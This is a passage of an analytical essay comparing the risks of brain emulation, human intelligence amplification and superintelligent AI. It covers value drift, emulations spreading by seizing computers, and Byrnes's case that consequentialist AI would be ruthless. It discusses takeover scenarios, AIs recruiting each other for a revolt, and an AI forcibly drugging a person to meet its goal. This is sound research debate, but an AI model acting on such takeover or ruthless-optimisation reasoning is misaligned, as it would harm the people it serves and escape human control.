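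One possible explanation is that correlation doesn't always break down at the extremes. Suppose the librarian divides all the world's resources between libraries and gardens. She gives libraries a weight of 0.6 and gardens 0.4, while her brother gives libraries 0.4 and gardens 0.6. If she decides everything, how badly he does depends on the shape of their values.

| How they value libraries and gardens | What she builds | What he gets, compared with his own best plan |
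|---|---|---|
| Value rises in step with resources for both of them | Libraries only | 67% |
| Both get less from each extra unit (square roots) | 69% libraries, 31% gardens | 92% |
| As in the first row for her, but to him either is worthless without the other | Libraries only | 0% |

Her plan is worthless to him only in the last row. Yudkowsky's example of boredom belongs in that row, because losing that one ingredient spoils all the rest. The AI researcher Katja Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet programs that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose. It is an open question whether a person who reflected for a thousand years would lose something equally important.

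The middle row is closer to the usual replies. A contributor to *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* notes that human brains are very similar and that people's moral views have converged considerably, even though modern life is already extreme compared with the conditions in which humans evolved. People can also trade. Many of their wishes concern their own lives, and the universe is big enough for the librarian and her brother to have a galaxy each. Another writer, in *AI alignment with humans but with which humans*, writes that the world could improve in ways that would please almost everyone.

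Vast resources let people compromise without giving up much, but don't make them want to. Someone who cares only about her own life may happily leave the next galaxy alone, but a zealot who wants every sinner punished won't, because he objects to sinners going unpunished there too. Carlsmith also warns that it is convenient to assume people would converge if they reflected, and that nobody has shown they would. In the best case, the librarian wants her brother to have what he wants. She then doesn't need to share or even understand his love of gardens, and her values can't conflict with his as long as she keeps that wish.

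Another reply is that if people with different values were a threat, ordinary population growth would be a disaster, because every baby will grow up to disagree with its neighbours about something and will reduce their share of power. Yet few people would expect to live better in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion, and more people also means more inventors, doctors and customers. So a difference in values isn't enough to make somebody dangerous. But the fragility argument concerns someone who gets all of the world's power, while a baby gets about one eight-billionth of it.

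### Whether a copy would stay loyal to the original

Wyeth (2025) considers a single person who wants a more capable successor to act for her, and asks whether her values would survive. He separates the question of whether an emulation would be enough from the question of whether anything else would do.

| Claim | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | An emulation can share its original's aims almost perfectly, even if those aims concern only the original |
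| Upload necessity | In practice, it is very hard to build a smarter agent that shares a typical person's aims unless it is built around an emulation of her | It is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation |

He is confident of weak sufficiency, and thinks an emulation that came to rule the world would carefully protect the person it came from. He believes strong sufficiency roughly holds for some people but not all, since people don't have to cooperate with their own copies. Torture would probably turn almost any emulation against its original, and running one ten thousand times faster than everything else until it went mad might do the same. He finds strong necessity plausible for nearly everyone, because a person's values may be about as complicated as their whole mind. A machine that tried to learn those values thoroughly might end up running a copy of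 the person.

Wyeth admits that devoted altruists are a possible counterexample to necessity. If two people care only about reducing suffering, each may serve the other's aims about as well as a copy would, though he suspects they would build slightly different ideal worlds.

He also expects even strong sufficiency to weaken over time. An emulation made once will drift from its original, and it would have to keep studying her to remember exactly what she wants. Eventually it might have only a general fondness for her, though that could still be enough to keep her alive and comfortable.

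Sufficiency is a much weaker assurance for everyone else, because an emulation of Stalin might be loyal to Stalin. Wyeth would address this by emulating a fairly large number of carefully selected people, so that the decent ones can restrain the rest.

### Whether endorsed change is drift

A reader told Wyeth that his own values had changed over the past ten years, so a much faster copy's values would soon differ from his. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse their own changes, and that he felt protective towards his younger self and found it hard to imagine wanting him dead. The reader thought the endorsement was mostly a tautology, since a person judges her new values by those same values. He thought it would be better to ask the earlier self, who might often reject the new values. As for wanting another version of himself dead, the reader could easily imagine one that, after centuries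 of change, would horrify him and that he would no longer regard as himself.

They also disagreed about childhood. The reader guessed that Wyeth at five would have wanted his adult self to spend his money on sweets and toys. Wyeth said he had wanted to play with swords then and still does. He thinks children are still forming and adult values are much steadier. The long-term studies partly support him, but an emulation could change far more as an adult than any child does.

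If drift means change that the earlier self would not have endorsed, some drift is an improvement. John Newton was a slave trader in his twenties, and in 1788, in his sixties, he published a pamphlet against the slave trade. His younger self would probably not have approved. That hardly matters to the people on the ships, who have far more reason to care whether Newton is chaining them up or trying to stop the trade. An amplified person's neighbours likewise have more reason to care how she will treat them than whether she has stayed true to herself.

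This also counts against freezing anyone's values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, the philosophers Dale and Saad argue that humanity's moral record and the evolutionary origins of its values are reasons to distrust human preferences. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people reproduce, which isn't necessarily good for anybody. They suggest a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views share influence over a decision.

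A committee could keep an early copy of the librarian and wake it every subjective decade to ask what it thinks of her. The copy would notice changes that she had stopped noticing, but it would know less than she does and might object to her best ideas as well as her worst. The committee would then have to decide which of them was mistaken, and the amplified librarian would be much better at arguing her case.

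## How the number, distribution and order of such minds change the risk

An amplified librarian would win most arguments with an ordinary committee, but she might lose some to a second librarian whom the committee had amplified equally. The second librarian could also stop the first from doing harm, or do harm herself.

Suppose each amplified person independently has a 10 per cent chance of turning ruthless. Whether amplifying more people is safer then depends on how many ruthless ones it takes to cause a disaster.

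| People amplified | Chance that at least one is ruthless | Chance that most are ruthless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | practically zero |

If any one of the amplified people could release a deadly epidemic before the others noticed, the middle column gives the risk, and it is safest to amplify one person or nobody. The last column is closer to the risk that one of them takes over the world, because the decent ones would resist.

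The figures in both columns hold only if people go wrong independently. If engineers scan every brain by the same method, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the method misses whatever makes people feel guilt in all of them, the risk that most of the emulations are ruthless can't fall much below 5 per cent, however many brains they scan. Adding more minds would also do little to reduce the risk if power corrupts nearly everyone who holds it.

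The last column also assumes that the amplified people stay equally strong, which is hard to arrange for software. If one of eleven emulations doubles its numbers four times, its 16 copies outnumber the other ten. To keep the eleven in balance, a committee would have to control how much computing power each one gets.

### A group that polices itself

Wyeth's plan depends on this kind of balance. Once engineers have tested the technology well, he would emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some turn out to be evil sociopaths, he expects the others to band together and enforce norms, as people do now. He says that if he were in the first batch, he would try to bring many more people into the second rather than try to rule alone.

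Small groups of powerful people have sometimes restrained their members. When the doge of Venice, Marino Faliero, plotted to make himself a prince in 1355, his fellow nobles had him beheaded, and the republic lasted another four centuries. In Rome, Caesar, Pompey and Crassus formed an alliance, but Crassus died in 53 BC, and four years later the other two were at war. Venice's ruling group was much larger and had much firmer rules, and both probably helped. But the Venetian nobles also ruled everyone else without giving them a vote.

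One reader of Wyeth's plan fears that someone could fill a private server with emulations and do anything to them without being noticed. A government might forbid this, but the reader thinks modern democracies are stable partly because the people could overthrow the government. Emulations confined to a server couldn't do this, so the reader expects that the government would gradually stop defending them. The reader adds that big differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading would allow bigger differences than ever.

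Wyeth replied that nobody can predict an emulated society in such detail, and that people would put a huge amount of work into a plan once uploading looked practical. He hopes the earliest emulations would shape the laws and culture that followed. Elsewhere he accepts that the record so far is poor, since countries with laws against animal cruelty also have factory farms. He thinks surveillance might be easier among emulations, though suffering could occur on a far larger scale.

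His answer works better for the first group than for everyone else. Each of the first eleven has a selfish reason to stop any of the others from seizing power, but not to stop a man who torments captives on his own server, because he doesn't threaten them.

Dai asked why the first emulations would upload anyone else once they had power. Wyeth said he couldn't be sure of being included, though he would fight for it. Wyeth also suggested choosing the early batches for philosophical competence, so that they don't make an early mistake permanent. Dai pointed out that philosophically competent people are much more likely than average to be atheists, so many others would oppose the plan as unrepresentative. A lottery would be fairer, but it would give up the benefits of selection.

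### Rivals who give up being human

Another reader asked what would happen if one company or government used only faithful emulations while a rival altered its emulations freely. The rival's minds might hold a million items in working memory, where people hold about seven. They might also split into several thinkers and merge again, or find advanced mathematics as natural as speech. The reader expects the altered minds to win, and after enough changes they would have little in common with the humans they came from.

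This resembles Shulman's argument that competition favours superorganisms, except that here the advantage comes from redesigning the mind. Wyeth suggests several ways the faithful side could win. Regulators could ban reckless modifications. Emulations could learn to improve themselves with almost no damage to their values, so a modest early lead would be enough. They might also become clever enough to cooperate against the companies. Or a small team of early emulations might end the race by a decisive act.

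A lead alone would only delay the rival. Suppose the faithful side starts with 90 per cent of all computing power. If the rival's share grows by 10 per cent a year relative to the faithful side's, the rival catches up in 23 years. At 1 per cent a year it needs about 220 years, but a fast emulation could live through them in a few months. The faithful side would have to use its lead to stop the rival, which would mean holding a great deal of power over everyone else. A small team that ended the race by itself would hold even more power.

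Dearnaley thinks no group of humans or emulations could manage this, so he wants a well-aligned AI to enforce the law. In *3. Uploading*, he calls this the only practical way to stop the smartest from exploiting the rest once people's IQs differ by more than a factor of two or three. He disagrees with people who hope uploading will make it unnecessary to align AI, because he thinks aligned AI is the only solution to the problem of uploading. Most emulations would also need the AI's protection, since thought police, torture and mind control would work better in a virtual world than in a physical one.

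If he is right, people should solve AI alignment before they emulate anyone, so they can't use emulations to help solve it. But his argument is about very large gaps in ability, so it gives less reason to fear a dozen emulations who run at similar speeds on hardware that ordinary people can switch off. His AI police would also hold more power than anyone they policed, so a mistake in their alignment would be worse than a mistake in choosing one emulation.

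### Slow computers and stolen ones

The size of the gaps depends partly on which technologies arrive first. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger probably depends on the order of the research leading up to emulation. Broadly, they think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

Suppose running one emulation at human speed costs $1 billion a year, the cost halves every two years, and a project can spend $10 billion a year.

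| Year in which emulation first works | Emulations the project can run that year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 320 |
| 20 | 10,240 |
| 40 | about 10 million |

If emulation works in year 0, people have forty years to adapt as the number of emulations rises from ten to ten million. They can find out whether emulations go mad, pass laws about copying and catch the first criminals while there are few of them. If the scanning takes until year 40, the ten million could all start work within a year. Sandberg also treats sufficient computing power as one of the requirements for emulation in a separate simulation of when it might arrive and how fast it might mature.

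Computers have improved much since 2014, but they might still be slow enough for emulations to start gradually. Scaling up the mouse estimates of Zanichelli and colleagues gives 1,200 to 2,400 terabytes of memory for a human emulation. With 100 gigabytes on each chip, a data centre of 100,000 chips could hold four to eight emulations. This estimate could be badly wrong. A sudden start also becomes more likely with every year in which data centres grow faster than brain scanning improves.

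Eckersley and Sandberg also think it may be safer to scan brains before anybody fully understands them, because the first population of emulations would then be larger. For example, laboratories might store thousands of scans that nobody can run yet. Once neuroscientists supplied the missing knowledge, emulations of thousands of different people could start running at about the same time, and none would have a long lead. If the understanding came first, whoever scanned the first brain might have the only emulation for years and know how to edit it.

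Eckersley and Sandberg call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. Having a thousand scans gives no protection if one company owns them all and runs only the most obedient ones. The advice also conflicts somewhat with the argument for slow hardware, because computers would keep getting cheaper while the scans sat in storage, and the larger population would then arrive more suddenly.

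"Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" treats the security of computing power as the most important condition. It argues that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over processor time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processor time is easy to steal.

Theft matters so much because an emulation can turn a stolen computer into another copy of itself, and the copy can steal more computers. If the copies break into new machines faster than defenders recover old ones, their number grows. At 2 per cent a day, one emulation would become a million in a little under two years, and at 20 per cent a day, in about 76 days. If defenders recover machines faster, the number shrinks and the outbreak dies out. When the two rates are nearly equal, a small improvement in defence could therefore determine whether one criminal emulation remains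 a nuisance or becomes a catastrophe.

A country whose computers are easy to capture could lose its industry, and perhaps its army, to a rival's emulations within weeks. That risk would give it a reason to attack the rival's data centres first. Secure computers would remove much of this motive on both sides. They would also protect the emulations from thieves, who could otherwise copy and enslave them.

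A poster in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science fiction project's forum, singles out one of the paper's scenarios, "The Attacker Always Wins", as disturbing. The poster adds that a highly competent non-human AI might be able to hack or enslave an emulation easily. If such an AI exists before the first emulation, the computers running emulations will have to withstand its attacks as well as those of people and other emulations.

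Whether emulation research should be open also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, open technology makes emulation safer, because many groups could run emulations and inspect the software without being able to take over each other's machines. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, because anyone who took over other people's computers would have a working program to run on them. Eckersley and Sandberg point to some arguments that security is achievable, and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free software.

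A closed emulation project can publish its code once security has improved, but nobody can take back published code after finding that computers are easier to break into than they seemed. However, a secret project could give a few people sole control of the first emulations, which they might not want to give up later. One compromise would be to publish the methods for studying brains and the safety tests early, and to hold back the program that runs an emulated person until independent attackers have failed to break into its hardware.

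### One dangerous transition or two

If emulation arrived sooner, it might also come before other kinds of superintelligence, but this would not necessarily reduce the total danger. Bostrom argued in 2014 that emulations may be less intelligent than other forms of AI could be, so people might still build those afterwards. As 80,000 Hours summarises the argument, humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions when it might have faced only one.

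Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe from AI if nobody makes emulations first, *e* the risk from the emulations themselves, and *b* the risk from AI that remains once emulations exist. Emulation first is safer only if

(1 − *e*)(1 − *b*) > 1 − *a*.

The table takes *e* to be 10 per cent.

| Risk from AI without emulations | Emulations must reduce it to below |
|---|---|
| 10% | Impossible |
| 30% | 22% |
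| 50% | 44% |
| 80% | 78% |

People have little reason to want emulations first if they think AI is fairly safe, but if they put the risk at 80 per cent, emulations would need to help only slightly to be worth having first. Similarly, 80,000 Hours holds that work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other AI is very dangerous and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to arrive first. The second condition is hard to meet now that other AI is so far ahead.

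Emulations might lower *b* by working on alignment at high speed. People would also have some practice with digital minds, and might understand emulations better than other AI because they have long experience of human intelligence. 80,000 Hours adds that emulation would come with more warning, since researchers would very likely emulate a simple animal such as a roundworm before a human. But emulations could raise *b* if some of them used their speed to build a more powerful AI.

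Emulation research could also lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain without copying a person, before it produced an emulation. Scanning and simulating brains may show researchers how brains work, and engineers could use that knowledge to build such an AI. Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI less safe than other kinds, so a project meant to replace a dangerous AI with a trusted human might help someone build a more dangerous one.

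### Partial emulations

In 2026, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT) developed this worry into a general case against emulation research. He accepts that a true emulation would be very powerful and cut off from humanity. He still thinks it would be well worth the risk, because he expects AI to kill everyone by default and an emulated person might become clever enough to prevent it. But he thinks partial progress, anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the way to emulation, would be harmful because AI developers would apply the researchers' findings to other systems.

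The balance of benefit and harm depends heavily on how often a project that makes serious progress goes on to finish. If a true emulation does 100 units of good and getting stuck partway does 20 units of harm, the project is worth starting only if its chance of finishing is above one in six. TsviBT thinks getting stuck is much more likely.

He expects slow and uneven progress because a brain has many parts that are hard to measure for different reasons. Some are too deep for the instruments to reach, some change over milliseconds and others over days, and some cell types are rare. Researchers will therefore be able to copy some abilities long before they can copy a person. He counts even an accurate long-term simulation of one neuron as a partial emulation, if it captures something that makes human brains powerful. But he doubts that anything less than a nearly complete person would be safe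 to trust.

TsviBT considers several ways around the problem and rejects them. A single secret project might publish nothing until it had emulated a whole person, but he thinks the work is too large and slow to stay secret. A project could also try to copy a brain without learning how it works, but he argues that anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy a piece of cortex, which AI developers could train for their own purposes. An emulation that left out the slow changes behind learning would be safer, but it might resemble a person for only a minute, and he thinks it would be about as useful as a language model.

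One commenter suggests emulating mice first, then small primates, because they are easier to test and unlikely to take over the world. TsviBT answers that somebody else could take the mouse's cortex, multiply it many times and train the result. The commenter also thinks leaks hardly matter, since AI companies are advancing quickly without brain research. TsviBT replies that an emulation could overtake those companies only if brains can do something their programs can't, and that a project that came close would already have put that ability into a computer.

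This is a good reply to people who want an emulation for its superior thinking, but people might also want one because they trust it. An emulated researcher known to be honest could be valuable even if she were no cleverer than existing AI, and her brain might then contain little that AI companies needed.

Byrnes agrees that an organisation aiming at a true human emulation would probably do harm. But he supports one part of the research, mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks the cortex uses a fairly uniform learning method that scientists have already described in tens of thousands of papers, so a complete wiring map would teach AI developers little more about it. Because such a map is a snapshot, it might show what an animal has learned but not how it learns.

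Byrnes thinks the inborn drives behind compassion come from a very different part of the brain, made up of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Specialists describe about ten more of these groups each year, so describing them all would take centuries. A wiring map could show them which groups to study first. If the map helped explain why people are kind, it might help engineers build an AI that was kind for the same reasons. Byrnes doesn't expect even a rough map of a human brain before about 2040.

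TsviBT is a little sympathetic to the idea that wiring maps are an exception, but he distrusts the reasoning. He says AI safety researchers have often accepted a small speed-up of AI in exchange for progress on alignment, with bad results. He compares the offer to a used car lot that may have a good car in it, where a buyer who can't tell which one should shop elsewhere. Byrnes answers that speeding up AI should count heavily against a project but not automatically rule it out, and that people still have to judge each project on its merits.

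TsviBT and Byrnes differ mainly about how likely alignment research is to succeed. If it has almost no chance in the near future, as TsviBT believes, helping it isn't worth even a slight speed-up of AI. Byrnes also expects it to fail, but he doesn't see a better option. It would also help to know whether researchers can map the wiring of the drives without mapping the wiring of the cortex. A whole-brain map includes both, but a project could begin with the regions that Byrnes cares about and stop there.

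### Smarter people instead of emulations

Human intelligence amplification avoids many of these hazards. A person with edited genes can't copy herself or run a thousand times faster, and nobody has to simulate her brain. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the world to halt development of superintelligent AI, support making people smarter so that they can solve alignment. According to TsviBT, Yudkowsky regards this as perhaps the main way out, provided people first delay the AI for some time.

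TsviBT agrees, and his 2025 essay gives several reasons beyond the reversal test. One is that people may have to get alignment right the first time, since a failure could kill everyone. They would then need theory rather than trial and error, and theory requires very able people. Developers who only want to make AI more powerful can instead learn from repeated failures.

Smarter people might also weaken the motive for building superintelligent AI. Its supporters promise cures for disease, cheap energy and longer lives, but millions of human geniuses could provide much of this without the risk from such AI. AI researchers can now dismiss warnings by telling themselves that the people giving them don't understand the technology. That would be harder if many people who were clearly smarter and better informed told them to stop.

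The companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons to expect the opposite. It distinguishes training known kinds of AI on a huge scale from searching for new ideas. Amplification would probably speed up the search for new ideas more, because that search depends more on difficult thinking. It is also harder to regulate, since it needs only ordinary computers and conversation. Large-scale training is easier to detect, but the groups doing it have the money to recruit amplified people.

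Amplified minds might speed up regulation much less than AI development. Lawmakers need time to understand a danger, negotiate and deal with lobbyists, and most of them will be people who are already alive and have not been amplified. Alignment may also benefit less. Many people can simultaneously try different ways to make an AI more powerful, but alignment researchers often have to understand one obstacle before they can see the next.

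Suppose that, at the present pace, AI would take 30 more years to become superintelligent and solving alignment would take 50. If amplified people double the speed of both, AI takes 15 years and alignment takes 25, so superintelligent AI still arrives first. For alignment to be solved in time, its research would need a speedup at least two thirds larger than AI's. Byrnes similarly objects that amplified people would be better at both kinds of research and leave the world in much the same position.

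The result changes if a treaty holds back AI for 30 calendar years. If the speed of thought doubled, alignment would be ready after 25 years, while the treaty would still last 30. So the case for amplification is much stronger with a halt than without one, provided the amplified people don't find a way around the treaty.

Even if access is wide, as TsviBT assumes, the first children to benefit might grow up as a close community and share the same mistakes, including mistakes about AI. Other people might trust them too much. AI developers might hurry to finish before the children grew up and interfered.

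One commenter thinks strong amplification is "quite likely" too slow compared with AI, and had written "very clearly" before TsviBT objected. The commenter expects AI to match humans in 5 to 20 years and to become superintelligent 1 to 10 years after that. Strong amplification might take 50 years, which the commenter calls a wild guess. Scientists would want to see one slightly modified generation reach adulthood before they attempted gains of 20 or 30 IQ points in the next.

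TsviBT thinks that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic amplification technically possible within 5 to 10 years. The children would then need to grow up, so the first of them could start work 20 to 30 years from now. The commenter forecasts superintelligence in 6 to 30 years. The children would start work before it arrived only if it took nearly as long as the commenter thinks possible, or if governments delayed it.

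TsviBT sees a substantial chance that AI will take many decades, and thinks brain implants or chemical signals might in theory work much faster than genetic methods. Even a few years could matter. If superintelligence has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in each year around 2050, having amplified people ready five years sooner adds about 10 percentage points to the chance that they come first.

If AI will arrive sooner than that, governments would have to halt its development for 20 years or more. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted over fifty years, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, North Korea left, and all four built nuclear weapons. A halt to AI would be harder to enforce if the only remaining obstacle to building it were a new idea, because inspectors can find a uranium plant far more easily than a few people with ordinary computers.

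## Humans as a reference class for superintelligence

If governments can't hold back AI for the decades it takes to raise amplified children, the first superintelligence will probably be a machine. Nobody has a superintelligent machine to study, so people often use what they know about humans to guess what one would be like.

To estimate the chance that a 60-year-old mountaineer will die this year, an insurer picks a reference class, a set of known cases on which to base the estimate. But she belongs to several classes, and each gives a different figure. Neither 60-year-olds nor mountaineers are a close match, because most people of 60 don't climb mountains and most mountaineers are younger than she is. There may be too few 60-year-old mountaineers to give a reliable figure. To choose a class, the insurer has to know something about what kills people, such as falls and weak hearts.

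Choosing a reference class is harder for superintelligence, which doesn't clearly belong to any class with a track record. We can still look at several classes and ask how the strong treated the weak in each.

| The strong | Source of their advantage | Do they need the weak? | Do they have ordinary human motives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who come into money or office by luck | Money, position | Yes | Yes |
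| Absolute rulers | Soldiers and police | Yes | Often not |
| States and companies | Numbers, money, organisation | Usually | Partly |
| Humans, towards other species | Thought, language, tools | For food and work | Yes, but few rules protect animals |
| An amplified human | Thought, speed, copies | Perhaps not | At first |
| A superintelligent machine | Thought, speed, copies | Perhaps not | Unknown |

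### How the strong have treated the weak

People who become powerful by luck mostly behave much as they did before. Cesarini and colleagues (2023) matched Swedish lottery records with criminal convictions and found no clear change in winners' conviction rates. The experiments in which randomly chosen leaders took their followers' money are less reassuring. Lucky people are a good reference class for the librarian's motives, because she didn't have to fight for her power either, but a poor one for the power itself. A woman who wins ten million dollars can hire a better lawyer, but the police can still arrest her. For a machine, the class is a poor match in both motives and power.

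Absolute rulers suggest a much worse outcome, and no other individuals have come as close to unchecked power over millions of people. But they are an imperfect comparison, because many of them fought for their position and all of them needed soldiers. If developers kept whichever version of a machine won the most contests, it might resemble these rulers more than the librarian would, since that selection would favour competitive minds much as court intrigue does.

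States and companies have a mixed record in how they treat weaker parties. In the 1970s Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers off Iceland, which has no army, but still gave way, partly because Iceland threatened to close a NATO base. In Bengal, the East India Company kept demanding land tax during the famine of 1770, which may have killed several million people. Hanson calls firms and nations "super-intelligent" in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), and thinks law and competition keep the peace among them much more than goodwill does. Both examples fit his view, because Iceland had something Britain wanted and no court or rival protected the Bengalis. States and companies are a good reference class for a large group of emulations or AIs that work together. But companies consist of people, who can strike, resign or leak documents, and who think no faster than the people they deal with.

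Humans are also far better at thinking than other animals, and this comparison usually gives the most pessimistic answer. Industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century. Most countries stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s, after many people had come to love whales, but also after whales had become scarce and other oils had replaced whale oil. It is hard to say how much people's love of whales would have helped if whale oil had still been valuable. The comparison fits the size of the gap in ability, but it is weaker in another way because whales didn't make or teach humans.

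The choice of reference class can determine the answer before anyone examines the new mind. To take invented figures, someone might guess that the strong do serious harm in 5% of cases like lottery winners, 50% of cases like rulers, 40% of cases like states and companies, and 90% of cases like humans' treatment of animals. Averaging the classes doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on the weights. Putting 70% of the weight on lottery winners and 10% on each other class gives an average of about 22%, while putting 70% on the treatment of animals gives about 73%. To choose the weights, one has to know why the strong behaved as they did and whether the same causes would operate in the new mind.

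### Human kindness as evidence

In a 2022 essay, Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope argued that AI alignment researchers had neglected humans, the only general intelligences they could examine. Some humans care about creatures much weaker than themselves. Parents love their babies, and some people give up meat for the sake of animals that can never repay them. Turner and Pope reasoned that something that happens during a human life must produce this care, and that people who understood the process might be able to reproduce it.

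To build AIs that care about others, engineers may only need to know how caring works in people, not why it evolved. This is a reply to the common objection that people evolved to care because it helped them have surviving children, and AIs won't evolve that way. The Wright brothers built an aeroplane without breeding birds, and aircraft that rely on the same aerodynamics as birds can lift a ton, which no bird can. The comparison is encouraging only up to a point, because nobody yet understands kindness as well as engineers understood lift when they built larger wings.

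The differences between people offer another reason for hope. Picking the kindest person out of a thousand takes about as much information as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions (2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024). If so little selection makes a noticeable difference, perhaps designers who could adjust the causes of kindness could make minds much kinder still. But variation among people doesn't show that a trait can be pushed far beyond the human range, just as the height of the tallest person in a thousand doesn't show that a person could grow to ten metres.

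People also use the human case to draw conclusions about superintelligence in general. A pessimist may say that if even a human would abuse vast power, we should trust a less human mind even less. An optimist may say that if a human would use it well, the danger comes from alien motives rather than from intelligence itself.

The two inferences aren't equally strong. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that great capability makes every mind dangerous, whatever its motives. If it doesn't, suppose an amplified human and a superintelligent machine each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being dangerous for other reasons.

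| What people learn about the amplified human | Chance that capability makes every mind dangerous | Chance that the machine is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 65% |
| She is dangerous | 46% | 73% |
| She is safe | 0% | 50% |

Finding her safe changes the estimate more, because one safe mind disproves the claim that capability makes every mind dangerous. The pessimist also needs to assume that a mind less like ours would have motives at least as bad as a human's. That isn't obvious for a vice like vindictiveness, since a chess program doesn't resent players who beat it.

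### AI as a descendant

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs will be humanity's descendants rather than competing aliens. He says that culture now shapes human behaviour more than DNA does, and that developers are passing on things like friendship, music, law and love of liberty to AIs. Natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, including very different ones, so he considers fighting AIs an evolutionary mistake. He compares fearing AI to proposing that nobody ever leave Earth because people in space would eventually outnumber those who stayed and might kill them.

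What natural selection favours is a weak guide to what people should want, and people who use contraception have already decided not to follow it. The comparison with space also overlooks that settlers on Mars would raise children with the same inborn capacity for sympathy as children on Earth, while an AI might inherit human songs and laws without that capacity.

Hanson also makes an argument that doesn't depend on natural selection. Human values have changed enormously over the centuries, and he expects them to change faster in future even without AI. Later generations of humans could deceive their elders, seize their property or kill them, and even peaceful ones will push them out of power. He thinks people worry so much more about AIs because they take sides. Those who side most strongly with humans against AIs also tend to think that humans are kinder, that human values change more slowly,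 and that AIs will be selfish and much like one another. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, another of his 2023 essays, he attributes the fear partly to prejudice and partly to dislike of change. That may explain why some people are afraid, but people who are prejudiced against AIs can still be right that a particular AI is dangerous.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith replies that some differences deserve fear. If Bob likes murder and is about to gain power, his neighbours aren't prejudiced for trying to stop him. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have human-like values because developers will train them for human jobs, and that he assumes laws would still protect humans once AIs held most of the real power. A law against theft does little for people who, like the Bengalis, can't enforce it.

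But Carlsmith concedes to Hanson that if human values would drift until the future held nothing that people now care about, that would be a reason to control future humans more, a conclusion he dislikes. People today may be glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix everyone's values. Carlsmith answers that nearly any creature is glad to have the values it has, and that beings who loved suffering would be glad nobody had stopped them from existing. He prefers to ask whether Aristotle would be glad that values changed, after hearing the case against slavery and thinking it over. Hanson doubts that such reasoning has had much effect on how values change.

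If Hanson is right about drift, the case for preferring amplified humans to AI is weaker, because the advantage of starting from a human mind would shrink with every generation.

One commenter under Carlsmith's reply adds that AIs may not side with each other just because they are AIs. Clever people could band together and rob everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a group and have little in common to fight for. An AI recruiting others for a revolt would also risk exposure each time it approached another AI. This is a good reason not to treat a million AIs as a single agent, but the reason is weaker if they are copies of the same program.

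### Why a machine might be ruthless anyway

Byrnes expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be far worse than a typical human unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. He is among the most pessimistic AI safety researchers, who consider even a 50 per cent chance of surviving continued AI development far too hopeful. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) presents his case as a debate with an optimist. The optimist points out that almost none of the minds anyone has met, whether humans or language models, are ruthless sociopaths, and asks why the next kind should be.

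Byrnes objects to treating the new mind as a random draw from that class. Minds don't appear at random, and the term AI covers everything from route-finding programs to language models. A frogfish and a human are both animals, but nobody would predict one's behaviour from the other's. He would rather ask how a particular kind of AI does difficult things, such as founding an innovative company and running it for years. Random actions would almost never achieve that, and he thinks only two explanations for such success work in practice.

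Byrnes describes two ways an AI can be able to do a task. One is by imitating people who know how to do it. He believes that present language models get nearly all their ability this way, and he thinks they aren't ruthless because they imitate people who aren't ruthless. The other is consequentialism, in which an AI searches for actions that will achieve its goals. He says such AIs are ruthless by default because they look for any means that works. For example, an AI that is supposed to make a person happy may find that forcibly drugging him is the surest way.

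Byrnes argues that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know, so developers who want a superintelligence will eventually turn to consequentialism, either by changing language models or by building something else. He sees humans as proof of how powerful consequentialism is, since they started with no textbooks and invented language, science and industry by seeking results. Humans also show that it need not be ruthless, because evolution gave them social drives such as Approval Reward. Nobody yet knows how to give a machine similar drives that work.

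To explain the limits of imitation, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years, then checking whether they have invented new sciences. If the models kept whatever ideas seemed right, errors would pile up, so he thinks they would have to judge ideas by results. Learning from results would gradually dilute what they had learned from human text. If a tenth of what remained were replaced each century, only about 12 per cent would be left after twenty centuries.

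But a mind can gain new knowledge without changing its aims. Over forty years, a doctor may discard most of what she learned at medical school and still want her patients to recover. So Byrnes also needs to show that a process that rewards results would erode any kindness that interfered with getting them. That is plausible if the process acts on the AI's motives, but less plausible if it only selects between theories of chemistry.

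One commenter makes a similar objection using people instead of programs. Adults who forgot everything after an hour, but could read and write, might still invent things by taking obsessive notes. They would be seeking results, but their social instincts would keep them from being ruthless. If language models have copied something like those instincts, perhaps they could also invent things without being ruthless. Byrnes answers that a language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not how Joe learns during that month if the subject is new to everyone. The commenter also notes that developers are using more and more reinforcement learning, so evidence from earlier models may not hold for long.

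Under Byrnes's argument, a faithful emulation of the librarian differs from the machine because it would have the social drives from the start. A partial emulation without those drives would count as a machine.

### Strange motives and safe behaviour

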